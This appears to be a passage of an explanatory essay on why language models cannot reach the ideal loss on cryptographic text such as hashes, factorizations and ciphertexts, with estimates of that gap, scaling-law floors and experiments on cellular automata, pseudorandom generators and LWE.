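They also describe three kinds of model that escape it, each with a drawback. An energy-based model scores a complete line and can easily check the solution, but it has no efficient way to write lines. A model with a stored table can look up the answer, but the table is impractically large. A latent-variable model writes hidden symbols before the visible ones, so it can choose a solution first and then write a formula to match. But it can't efficiently calculate the probability of a given line, because many different hidden strings could have led to it.

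Today's reasoning models, which write notes before answering, resemble the latent-variable model. But when someone else supplies the formula, a reasoning model has to search for a solution in its notes. A program that writes a polynomial amount of notes still runs in polynomial time, so Theorem 4.3 applies to it too.

### Particular functions, particular sizes and quantum computers

The theorems do not identify which functions are one-way, and the weaknesses found in 2026 show that trusted cryptography can be flawed. If a generator turned out to be easy to break, Theorem 4.3 would still apply to text from secure generators but not to text from that one.

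The theorems also hold only for "large enough" n, with no stated threshold, so strictly they imply nothing about a generator with a 256-bit seed. But the steps in the proof of Theorem 4.3 work at any size. A model with an excess loss below 230 bits on such a generator's text would give a test that separates the generator's output from random strings by almost one percentage point, and the test would take little longer to run than the model. So a claim about the gap for a particular generator is exactly as trustworthy as the claim that no such test exists within the same computing time.

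Polynomial time is also a very loose limit. A program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, but nobody could run it. Finzi and colleagues suggest that finer distinctions, such as between quadratic and higher polynomial time, may matter more for machine learning than for cryptography.

The answer also depends on the type of computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer. It works by finding how often a sequence repeats. For 15, one such sequence is the remainders when the powers of 2 are divided by 15. They are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. (If a starting number doesn't work, one tries another.) For a number with hundreds of digits, the period can be about as large as the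 number itself, and no known method finds it quickly on an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer can find it efficiently.

If efficient predictors may use quantum computers, the achievable loss on a list of products and their factors is close to the ideal loss. Theorem 4.3 doesn't depend on factoring, though. Its proof turns a good model into a test by running it, which also works for a quantum model. The theorem then requires a generator whose output even quantum computers can't tell from random, and cryptographers have candidates based on problems for which nobody has found a fast quantum method. Quantum computers also help much less with hashes than with products. The best general quantum search reduces the number of tries to roughly its square root, so finding one input among 2²⁵⁶ would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

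## How large the gap is in real text

The text with the seed was constructed for a proof, but real web pages do contain factorizations, hashes and encrypted messages. The estimated gap between the ideal loss and the achievable loss can be hundreds of bits for a single hash or factorization, and thousands for an encrypted message. Such text is rare, so it has little effect on the average loss over a whole training set. The estimates assume that no efficient predictor can do much better than the best published methods, which nobody has proved.

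### A 2,048-bit product and its factors

A 2,048-bit RSA number is the product of two 1,024-bit primes. In decimal it has 617 digits, and each prime has about 309. Around one in 710 numbers of the primes' size is prime, so a randomly chosen 1,024-bit prime has about 1,013 bits of entropy. Two such primes, listed smaller first and with a product of exactly 2,048 bits, have about 2,025 bits of entropy together. The primes determine the product, so the ideal loss on a line containing all three numbers is also about 2,025 bits, whether the product or the primes come first.

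If the primes come first, an efficient predictor can get very close to this. It can't determine in advance which primes the author chose, but it can rule out final digits that would make a number composite, because computers can quickly test whether a number is prime even when they can't factor it. It then multiplies the primes and predicts the product with no loss.

If the product comes first, the predictor loses about 2,045 bits on it, some 20 bits above the ideal, because there is no known quick way to tell which large numbers have exactly two prime factors. It then loses roughly another 1,000 bits on the smaller prime if it treats the digits as random. It loses nothing on the other prime, which it can compute by dividing the product by the smaller one.

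### Working out the second half of a prime

An efficient predictor can halve those 1,000 bits, because it can calculate the rest of the prime once it has read the first half. *Finding a Small Root of a Bivariate Integer Equation* (Coppersmith, 1996) shows how to factor a product N in polynomial time, given the leading bits of one prime, if the number of known bits is a quarter of the length of N in bits. For a 2,048-bit product, that is 512 bits, or half of the prime.

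The idea works even on 8051. Suppose a predictor has read the product and the first digit of the smaller prime, which is 8. The prime is then 80 + x for some digit x. Now take the expression

(x + 80)(x − 100) + 8051 = x² − 20x + 51

For the right digit, x + 80 is the prime itself, and 8051 is a multiple of the prime, so the whole expression must be a multiple of it too. But as x goes from 0 to 9, the right-hand side stays between −48 and 51, and the prime is at least 80. The only multiple of the prime in that range is 0. The predictor therefore only has to solve x² − 20x + 51 = 0, which gives x = 3 or x = 17. Only 3 is a digit, so the prime is 83. (The other solution gives 80 + 17 = 97, the other factor.)

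The 100 keeps the expression small, because 80 × 100 is close to 8051. For numbers with hundreds of digits, one such choice is not enough. May's *Lattice-based Integer Factorization* describes how to combine several polynomials instead. At the right x, each polynomial is a multiple of the same power of the prime, such as its square. An algorithm by Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász finds a combination with very small coefficients, which is also a multiple of that power at the right x. If the coefficients are small enough to guarantee that its value there is below that power, the value must be 0, and standard methods can solve the equation. Five polynomials are enough to recover the last two fifths of the prime's digits, and larger collections extend this to half.

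With this method, a predictor loses about 510 bits on the first half of the smaller prime and almost nothing after that. Adding the 20 bits on the product gives a total gap of about 530 bits. An earlier method by Rivest and Shamir needed 683 bits, a third of the length of N, so Coppersmith reduced the lowest loss anyone knew how to reach on the same text by about 170 bits.

Extra computing time helps very little. May explains that running the method c times searches a range c times as large. A predictor that ran it a million times could start filling in digits about 20 bits sooner, but would still lose about 490 bits on the prime. It is an open question whether the larger range can be searched without the extra runs.

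These figures are what an efficient program could achieve. But a network that has never learned the method and has a fixed number of steps per digit would lose the full 1,000 bits.

### A hash before a random string or a password

Suppose a line gives a SHA-256 hash and then its plaintext, a string of 256 random bits. The plaintext determines the hash, so the line has 256 bits of entropy. The ideal predictor loses about 255 bits on the hash and about 1 on the plaintext, because some hashes probably belong to more than one 256-bit string. An efficient predictor that can't reverse the function loses 256 bits on each, so the gap is 256 bits. The gap disappears if the plaintext comes first.

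One SHA-256 hash adds at most 256 bits to the gap, however long its plaintext is. If the hash precedes a novel, an efficient predictor can treat the hash as random, lose 256 bits on it, and then predict the novel as well as it would have without the hash. The ideal loss on the hash and the novel together is the same as on the novel alone, because the novel determines the hash.

If the author picks one of a million equally likely common passwords, the line has only about 20 bits of entropy. As with guessable phrases, a predictor with the list has time to hash every password on it. It loses about 20 bits on the first five characters of the hash and almost nothing on the rest of the line, so there is practically no gap. A predictor that can't run the hash function loses 276 bits, 256 on the hash and 20 on the password.

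A leaked list of real passwords would probably contain both kinds. If 60% of the passwords were on the predictor's list and the other 40% were random 256-bit strings, the average gap would be 40% of 256, or about 102 bits per line.

### English text under a 128-bit key

The gap on a ciphertext has no such limit, because it grows with the length of the message. Suppose a web page shows only the ciphertext of a 1,000-byte English message, encrypted with AES under a random 128-bit key. Good language models lose about 1 bit per character on English, so 1,000 bits is a reasonable estimate of the message's entropy. The key adds 128 bits, which brings the ideal loss on the ciphertext to about 1,128 bits. An efficient predictor that can't break AES has to treat each byte as random, so it loses 8 bits per byte, or 8,000 bits in total.

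To come so far below 8 bits a byte, the ideal predictor has to identify the key from the ciphertext. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1949 how much ciphertext this takes. He called it the unicity distance:

unicity distance = H(K) / D

H(K) is the entropy of the key. D is the redundancy of the language, meaning the number of bits by which each character falls short of being completely random. A byte can hold 8 bits and a character of English has about 1, so D is about 7. For a 128-bit key, the distance is 128/7, or about 18 characters. (For a cipher that uses only the 26 letters, each letter can hold 4.7 bits. If English has 1.5 bits per letter, D is 3.2 and the distance is 40 letters.)

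The formula comes from counting keys. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and decrypting the start of the ciphertext with a wrong one gives an effectively random string. About one in 2⁷ⁿ random strings of n bytes reads as English. After 10 bytes, about 2⁵⁸ wrong keys still give readable English, and after 18 bytes, about four do. After 25 bytes, the chance that any do is less than one in a hundred trillion.

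So the ideal predictor loses about 8 bits on each of the first 18 or so characters, 146 bits in all, and about 1 bit on each of the other 982, as it would on ordinary English. The total is the same 1,128 bits. The gap is about 6,870 bits, far more than for a hash or a factorization.

Printing the message first closes the gap for a hash but not for a ciphertext. An efficient predictor that has read the message still can't predict its encryption, because the text doesn't include the key. Its loss is 1,000 bits on the message and 8,000 on the ciphertext, while the ideal loss on the two together is still 1,128 bits. The gap closes only if the key appears before the ciphertext.

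Many encryption programs compress a message before encrypting it, which makes the gap smaller. If the 1,000 bytes shrink to 400, an efficient predictor loses 3,200 bits on the ciphertext, and the gap falls to about 2,070.

### Hashes, keys and ciphertexts in a corpus

The effect of such text on a model's average loss depends on the gap per character and on how common the text is. In the table, the primes and product are written in decimal, and everything else except the password is in hexadecimal. All losses are in bits.

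| Text | Ideal loss | Efficient predictor's loss | Gap | Gap per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 1,024-bit primes, then their product | 2,025 | 2,025 | about 0 | about 0 |
| The product, then the primes | 2,025 | 2,555 | 530 | 0.4 |
| SHA-256 hash, then 256 random bits | 256 | 512 | 256 | 2.0 |
| SHA-256 hash, then one of a million passwords | 20 | 20 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1,000 bytes of English, encrypted | 1,128 | 8,000 | 6,870 | 3.4 |

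Most random-looking strings on the web don't belong in the table's rows with a gap. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of randomly generated API keys (passwords that programs use to identify themselves), file paths and hashes, from which a model can learn almost nothing. A random key that nothing else on the page determines is as unpredictable to the ideal predictor as to any other, so it raises the ideal loss and the achievable loss by the same amount. The same is usually true of the hash beside a download link. The file is not on the page, and if the ideal predictor is uncertain enough about its contents, it can't predict the hash either.

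Other strings look random but are not hard to predict. Base64, a way to write binary data in 64 printable characters, turns "hello" into aGVsbG8=. A network that hasn't learned the encoding may have a loss of up to 6 bits per character. But an efficient program can decode Base64, so if the encoded data is ordinary English, training could in principle remove most of that loss. A programming tutorial might also set a random seed of 42 and then print ten random numbers. An efficient predictor could predict all ten by running the generator from that seed.

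Developers also remove some of this text before training. The team behind StarCoder2, an open model for writing code released in 2024, discarded files in which base64, hexadecimal and similar strings made up more than half of the characters, or in which any one such string was longer than 1,024 characters. The length limit would catch a 1,000-byte ciphertext, which takes up 1,336 characters in base64, but a 64-character hash in an ordinary program would get through.

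Few developers publish counts of the hashes and ciphertexts that remain, so any estimate of their effect has to assume a share. If a fraction s of the tokens belongs to text with a gap of g bits per token, the average gap over the whole corpus is

s × g

Suppose that one token in ten thousand belongs to an encrypted English message, and that each of these tokens represents one byte. Then g is about 6.9 bits, and the average gap is 0.0007 bits per token. A training set of ten trillion tokens would then contain the equivalent of a million encrypted messages of 1,000 bytes each. The average gap would reach 0.1 bits per token if about one token in seventy belonged to an encrypted message.

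### Pairs that a model can memorise

The gap also disappears for any pair that a network has memorised. The smaller factor of RSA-896 is 448 bits, or 56 bytes, long. A network trained on Weis's page often enough could store those bytes and output the factor without being able to factor anything. The same is true of any single published factorization, since a program that contains the answer can output it quickly. This is why the definition of a one-way function uses random inputs rather than a famous example.

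Hashes repeat surprisingly often. The SHA-256 hash of an empty text, which begins e3b0c442, appears in many programs and log files because software often hashes empty files. Code repositories also contain lock files, which record the exact version of each package that a project uses, often with its hash. The same hash can therefore appear in every project that uses the same version of a popular package. A network that has memorised such a hash may have a loss of several bits on the first few characters, until they identify the hash, and very little loss on the rest.

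A network could also memorise a table of common passwords and their hashes. Ten hexadecimal characters are enough to tell a million hashes apart in nearly every case, so a table of a million passwords needs 5 megabytes for the hashes, plus space for the passwords themselves. Well-designed websites prevent the use of such tables by adding a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that the same password has a different hash on each account. If the salt is on the page, however, a predictor can still use trial hashing by adding the salt to each candidate before running the hash function.

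Memorisation matters most when there are few possible examples. There are 21 two-digit primes, which form only 210 pairs of different primes, so a network could memorise every line like "8051, 83, 97". For 1,024-bit primes there are about 2²⁰²⁵ possible lines. No training set could contain more than a negligible share of them, so a test with freshly chosen primes would measure factoring rather than memory.

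### The constant in scaling laws

Measured losses might seem to offer a more direct way to find the entropy of real text. Developers forecast losses with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to the size of the network and the amount of training text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For DeepMind's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.08 and the third is 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94 nats. As N and D grow, both terms shrink towards zero, leaving only the constant. Researchers often call this constant, which equals 2.44 bits per token, the irreducible loss.

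The constant in the formula is the loss that would remain for this kind of network at any size, so it may be higher than the entropy of the text. Some of that loss comes from real uncertainty about what people will write. Some may come from ciphertexts that no efficient predictor can forecast, or from patterns that an efficient program could predict but these networks never learn.

Measurement can't separate the real uncertainty from the cryptographic part. Suppose two training sets are identical except for some million-bit strings, which are coin flips in one set and the output of a secure pseudorandom generator in the other, with a new 256-bit seed for each string. Each string has a million bits of entropy in the first set and at most 256 in the second. If someone trained networks of many sizes on both sets, a noticeable difference between the loss curves would distinguish the generator's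 output from coin flips, which by definition no efficient test can do. The curves and the constants fitted to them must therefore be practically the same for any training runs that people could carry out.

The constant is imprecise even as an estimate of where the loss of these networks will level off, because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's formula to the same experiments and got 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference is about 0.18 bits per token, more than 250 times the average gap from the million encrypted messages. A larger network's loss might also fall below the curve if the network learned something that no smaller one had, such as how to decode base64.

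### OpenAI's losses and the unknown floor

The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 go far beyond Chinchilla's range, but they don't show where the floor is either. They are in nats per token, because OpenAI's measure, log-perplexity, is the average loss calculated with natural logarithms (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 is 1.43 bits, GPT-4's 0.91 is 1.31 bits, and the 0.76 at which models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics is 1.10 bits. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 1 bit per token. These losses are below DeepMind's constant of 1.69 because they were measured on different text, split into different tokens, and code is usually easier to predict than prose.

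Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, his post lists an "Unknown floor" among four difficulties with this plan. The floor is the lowest loss that networks can reach. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the removable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 12.5% if it is 0.20. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because they think there are already good reasons to slow AI progress, wherever the floor is.

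The measurements do set an upper limit on the floor, since it can't be higher than a loss that some model has already reached. At least 0.23 of GPT-3.5's 0.99 was therefore due neither to entropy nor to calculations that a network can't do. This is a third of a bit per token, several hundred times the estimated gap from encrypted messages. But a measured loss can't set a lower limit, because a better predictor might always exist. A high loss can even come from a trivial defect. Larsen and colleagues point out that an extremely capable model could have infinite perplexity just because it never outputs the letter Z.

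The trend doesn't show where the floor is either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, with a break in February 2026, and straight lines have no floor. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in less than five years. If the code contains any real uncertainty, the loss can't reach zero, so the fall has to slow down eventually. A scaling law with a constant term also implies diminishing returns from equal increases in size, but OpenAI's losses have fallen about seven times faster since the break. The loss curve for Anthropic's models that Kaplan published on December 4, 2026 also falls over time.

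The measurements may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of held-out text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. The article considers this unlikely but possible. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this.

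The choice of tokenizer affects the reported loss because the loss is an average per token. If a model's total loss on a file is 1,200 bits, that is 1.2 bits per token when the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, but 1.5 when it splits it into 800. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models' losses per token look lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would avoid the problem.

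The published losses also don't reflect what a model could work out with more time. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI said chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce its perplexity. A model with a hashing program might find a common password by trying a million candidates, but the underlying predictor's loss would not reflect this.

Hashes and keys probably account for little of the floor, whatever its value. Suppose that one in a thousand tokens in OpenAI's code belongs to a random-looking string and has a loss of 8 bits. These tokens would add 0.008 bits, or 0.0055 nats, to the average loss, which is less than 1% of 0.76. Most of that would be real entropy, because the code would not contain whatever determines the strings. The rest of the floor would come from ordinary code. Some of it must be real uncertainty, because a programmer could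 have chosen another name for a variable or worded a comment differently. Some may be computational, as when a test contains the result of a long calculation that a programmer ran once and copied in. Nobody has a method for measuring how much of the loss on ordinary code is of each kind.

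## Whether training on such text teaches a network anything

The entropy of real text is unknown, so nobody can tell how much of a network's loss on it is excess. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating text with their own program, which lets them calculate the ideal loss and compare it with a trained network's. In such experiments, networks have learned a great deal from some hard-to-predict text and nothing from other text. The main difference is whether a method that is only partly correct lowers the loss.

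### Three obstacles

Even when the context determines the next token, a network can fail to predict it for any of three reasons. First, the network may be unable to express the calculation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps they can do per token. Second, gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps to lower the loss, may never find weights that do the calculation, even if they exist. Third, there may be no efficient algorithm for the calculation, in which case neither a larger network nor better training would help.

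A high loss is compatible with all three. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as an ordinary program that solves the task quickly, or a second training run in which the same network succeeds.

### Rule 30 forwards and backwards

Finzi and colleagues ran experiments on cellular automata in which each cell in a row holds 0 or 1 and changes at each step according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 30, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. The row 0001000 becomes 0011100 and then 0110010, and longer runs soon look random.

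They trained transformers on pairs of rows, a random starting row and the row eight steps later, with the ends of each row joined in a ring. When the starting row came first, the loss reached the entropy. When the later row came first, the loss stayed above the entropy as they lengthened the rows. They also wrote the forward calculation in RASP-L, a programming language designed to match what transformers can do, which showed that a transformer can express it.

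Finzi and colleagues note that people believe rule 30 to be one-way, which would make the lack of an efficient algorithm the obstacle. But an ordinary program that sees the whole row can easily reverse eight steps. The rule implies

old left neighbour = new value XOR (old value OR old right neighbour)

where OR gives 1 if either input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if the inputs differ. If the program guesses two adjacent cells of the previous row, it can work out the cell to their left, then the next, and so on round the ring until it returns to the cells it guessed and can check them. There are only four possible guesses, so a row has at most four predecessors, and at most 4⁸, or 65,536, starting rows can lead to it in eight steps. A computer can work through that many very quickly. The gap therefore reflects the limits of the network or its training. (Rule 30 is a better candidate for a one-way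 function when only part of each row is visible.)

### Rows that networks learn fully, partly or not at all

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. They compared three rules, with 100 million tokens of data for each.

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, leaving the original row shifted by 48 places. The networks had little to learn, and the loss fell quickly to its minimum. With rule 30, the loss did not fall. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and the loss kept falling slowly during training. Epiplexity, the amount of structure that the networks could learn, was much higher for rule 54 than for the other two rules.

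Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30's output as intractable to predict with limited computation, but this is true only if the limit is very tight. Running the rule takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which any computer can do in a fraction of a millisecond, so an efficient algorithm exists. Either the networks had too few layers to carry out so many successive steps, or training did not find the right weights.

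A further comparison on rule 54 suggests that the number of steps matters. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others produced the intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, apparently by learning how the travelling patterns move and collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because they had found the rule itself, which is much shorter than a catalogue of patterns.

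### Inferring what the writer left out

Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can require abilities that writing it did not. Finzi and colleagues tested this on a small scale. A program ran the cellular automaton rule 30 for four steps on a random row of 32 cells, then printed the starting row without its first h cells, followed by the final row. The program computed the final row from all 32 cells, but the network had to infer the missing ones from the final row as it read.

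The loss on the result fell to h bits, the lowest possible, since the h missing cells were random. The computing power needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues think the networks tested all 2ʰ ways to fill in the missing cells and ruled out those that didn't match the part of the result already seen. This method is much like hashing candidate passwords, and it becomes impractical just as quickly. With 5 missing cells there are 32 candidates, but with 60 there are about 10¹⁸.

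They also tried a version that doesn't require brute force. The program first printed a table of how likely each symbol in an alphabet of eight was to follow each other one, with part of the table missing. It then used the full table to write 512 symbols. The networks first learned to use the visible part of the table, and later also learned to estimate the missing part by counting which symbols had followed which in the text so far. Their final loss matched the theoretical value for using both methods, although the program itself never did this counting.

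These results support Yudkowsky's claim that training can teach a predictor to do something the text's writers did not do. But the networks succeeded only where inference was easy or the number of candidates was small.

### Chess games with the final position first

Chess records give a less artificial example. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on games from the website Lichess in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which is easy to compute from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to predict moves that would lead to it.

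Both formats contain the same information and have the same ideal loss. With enough computing power, the networks had a higher loss when the position came first, but their epiplexity was also higher. With little computing power, the two formats gave the same results, probably because the networks learned only simple patterns common to both.

Unlike with a hash, a network can use a final chess position to improve its predictions even if it only partly understands how the position arose. If White has only one rook left, the network can give a higher probability to moves that lose or exchange a rook, even if it can't reconstruct the game. Each further thing it learns about how positions arise lowers the loss a little more.

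After some further training, the networks trained on the harder format, in which the position comes first, were also clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Both kinds of network were equally good at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues attribute the difference to a richer internal representation of the board. A simpler reason may be that these networks had already practised reading a position and making predictions from it, as both new tasks require, whereas the others had only had to write positions down.

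### Reading ordinary text backwards

Order also makes a small difference in ordinary language. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of identical networks on the same web text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. The ideal loss is the same in both directions, but their 405-million-weight networks had a higher loss backwards, by 0.76% in English and 2.65% in French.

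In English the difference is about 0.03 bits per token. At least that much of the backward network's loss must be excess, so this is one of the few direct measurements of excess loss on real text. The difference generally grew with the size of the network and the length of the context. It appeared in all eight languages in the main comparison and didn't depend on the direction in which the researchers built the tokenizer. Very small networks showed almost no difference, and the smallest English one predicted slightly better backwards.

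Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest computational hardness as one explanation, and illustrate it with products of primes below 100,000. Each line gave the smaller prime, the larger prime and then their product. They reported losses in nats, which convert to these numbers of bits:

| Number | Ideal loss, forwards | Network's loss, forwards | Ideal loss, backwards | Network's loss, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
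| Smaller prime | 13.0 | 13.0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Larger prime | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Product | 0 | 6.6 | 25.5 | 31.1 |

Reading backwards, the network was given the product first, then had to predict the larger prime and finally the smaller one. It learned to divide almost perfectly but hardly learned to factor. Seeing the product reduced its loss on the larger prime by only 0.82 bits. Even this reduction probably didn't come from factoring, because the size of the product alone reveals something about the primes. A product close to 10 billion, for example, requires both to be close to 100,000. If one treats the primes as evenly spread, the product's size carries 0.83 bits of information about the larger prime, almost exactly the reduction observed.

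Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish calculations that a network can't represent from those it can't learn. They argue that factoring is probably one it can't represent, since a network that could factor would be an efficient factoring algorithm. That argument applies to large primes. There are only 9,592 primes below 100,000, so a program can factor any of these products by trying each prime. The network also lost 6.6 bits on the forward multiplication, which has a well-known efficient method. Its results therefore show the limits of this network and its training, not the hardness of factoring.

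Their other explanation fits ordinary language better. They point out that when each output bit of a rule depends on only a few input bits, each output bit of the reverse rule usually depends on many more. The rules they tested are linear, so a computer can reverse them quickly, but networks still learned changes to them more slowly when predicting backward. If people tend to use language whose rules are simple in the direction they speak it, predicting it backward will be somewhat harder even without anything like a one-way function.

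In *Reversal Invariance*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues that the training loss does not depend on direction, and predicts that networks trained on normal and reversed text should have indistinguishable learning curves. However, the proof reverses both the text and the direction in which the network reads it. These changes cancel out, so the network still predicts each token from the ones that originally came before it. Papadopoulos and colleagues changed only one of the two. Sahasrabudhe ran no experiments, but cites earlier work in which reversed training gave comparable results, a description that could easily include a difference of less than 1%.

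### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Many programs use random number generators that are fast but not secure. One of the simplest, the linear congruential generator, calculates each number from the one before:

next number = (a × last number + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a first number of 1, it produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on. Odd and even numbers alternate, so a network that has noticed only this can rule out half the possibilities and reduce its loss from 4 bits per number to 3. The remainders after division by 4 repeat in the order 1, 0, 3, 2, and learning this saves another bit.

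In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) found that transformers learn such generators in much this way. They tested the networks on values of a and c that hadn't appeared in training, so the networks had to infer the pattern from the earlier numbers in the sequence. For m = 2,048, a single layer was enough. Its accuracy jumped each time the number of earlier values reached a power of 2, when one more binary digit had completed its cycle. Larger networks could predict generators with m as high as 2³², about 4 billion.

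When m also varied, the networks needed at least three layers. They first learned to copy sequences that repeated within the context, and only much later did they suddenly learn the rule behind longer ones. Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the shallower networks could not express the method or just could not learn it.

*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studied permuted congruential generators, which scramble each number and discard part of it before output. The Python library NumPy uses one by default. Transformers learned versions with moduli up to 2²². Even when a simpler generator output only one bit of each number, a network reached 95% accuracy by the 256th bit.

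At m = 2²⁰, a network trained from scratch was stuck at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. A network of the same design did far better when it started from weights trained on a generator with a smaller m. The design can therefore represent a good method, but gradient descent did not find one from random weights in 75,000 steps. Mixing a few easier sequences into the training data also helped.

This does not make the full-sized generators predictable, because the networks needed about ½√m earlier numbers to reach 90% accuracy. That is 128 numbers when m is 2¹⁶, but 2⁶³ for NumPy's generator, where m is 2¹²⁸. Cryptographers already have a better attack, which recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs, but it requires knowing a and m and can take up to 20,000 hours of processor time. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work.

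### Learning a secret from noisy sums

Researchers have also trained networks to attack a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Learning with errors, or LWE, is the basis of several encryption systems designed to resist quantum computers. It involves a fixed secret list of numbers s. For each of many random lists a, an attacker sees

b = a·s + e mod q

where a·s means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and e is a small random error. If q = 16, s = (1, 0, 1) and a = (3, 7, 9), then b is 12, apart from the error.

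*SALSA* (2022) introduced an attack that trains a transformer to predict b from a. If the network does better than chance, the attacker can use it to recover the secret. One way is to add q/2 to a single entry of a and see whether the prediction changes. In the example, adding 8 to the first entry of a changes b from 12 to 4, so the first entry of the secret is 1. Adding 8 to the second entry leaves b unchanged, so the second entry of the secret is 0.

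A network with s stored in its weights could easily compute b, but training would first have to find s. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method, including gradient descent, can do this for large problems with secrets chosen completely at random. A network can therefore fail to learn a function that it could easily compute once learned. The same applies to text encrypted throughout with one fixed AES key.

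The first version of the attack recovered only secrets with about three nonzero entries, which an attacker could also have found by trying every possibility. Later versions first use lattice reduction, a standard method that combines samples so that most entries of *a* become small. *SALSA PICANTE* (2023) reports recovering a secret with 31 nonzero entries out of 256, one of 2¹³³ possible secrets, in 70 hours. A classical attack run on the same machines took over 230 hours.

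The most recent results come from Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*. By using more data and showing the network the same examples repeatedly, they recovered secrets that were mostly zeros, with as many as 75 nonzero entries out of 512. When q was smaller and lattice reduction worked less well, they managed only 12. *NoMod* (2025), which presents a rival attack, notes that the original SALSA became less effective as the lists got longer or the secret had more nonzero entries.

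Lattice reduction helps because it makes the entries of a smaller, so a network can lower its loss by finding only part of the secret. Suppose the secret has three entries equal to 1 and the rest are 0, and a network has found two of the three. If the entries of a can be any number from 0 to q − 1, the missing term is equally likely to be any of these numbers, and so is b, so the network's loss is no lower than if it had found none. If the entries are small, the missing term can change the sum only slightly, so the network can guess b more accurately.

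Without lattice reduction, harder problems require much more training. For lists of 64 numbers, Alfarano and colleagues recovered secrets with three nonzero entries after showing a network a million examples once each. For six nonzero entries and noisy data, they used 50 million examples, 20 times each, which is a thousand times as much training. The nonzero entries can be placed in 41,664 ways if there are three and about 75 million ways if there are six, roughly 1,800 times as many. The network may therefore have been doing little better than searching through the possibilities.

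### Why a strong hash teaches nothing

The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has no pattern, even a partial one, that a network could learn. If the output consistently shifted some weight in a direction that coin flips did not, training would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, and no efficient way exists. The network therefore learns only that 0s and 1s are equally common.

In theory, a network might start with a tiny advantage that training could build on. But if it guesses each bit correctly with probability ½ + δ, it takes about 1/δ² examples to distinguish the advantage from luck. Ten trillion examples could reveal an advantage as small as about three in ten million, but testing a trillion of the 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds gives an advantage of only about 10⁻⁶⁵.

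Training a network to recover an unguessable plaintext from a strong hash teaches it just as little. Even computing the hash from the plaintext, which a public algorithm does efficiently, is hard to learn from examples. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 rounds. A network that carried out the first 30 correctly and the rest wrongly would predict the hash no better than one that carried out none, so gradient descent gets no signal from partial progress.

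Transformers also tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, which *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped alone. A function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1, while one that reports whether 20 bits contain an odd number of 1s has a sensitivity of 20. Flipping any input bit of a good hash changes each output bit about half the time, so with a 256-bit input, each output bit has a sensitivity of about 128.

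In experiments where some input bits were wrong during training, transformers often learned a function simpler than the true one. It did nearly as well as possible on the noisy data but made mistakes on clean data. In a case designed to make the network settle on such a function, adding a penalty on high sensitivity during training let it learn the true one. The network could therefore express the true function, but ordinary training had led it to a different one.

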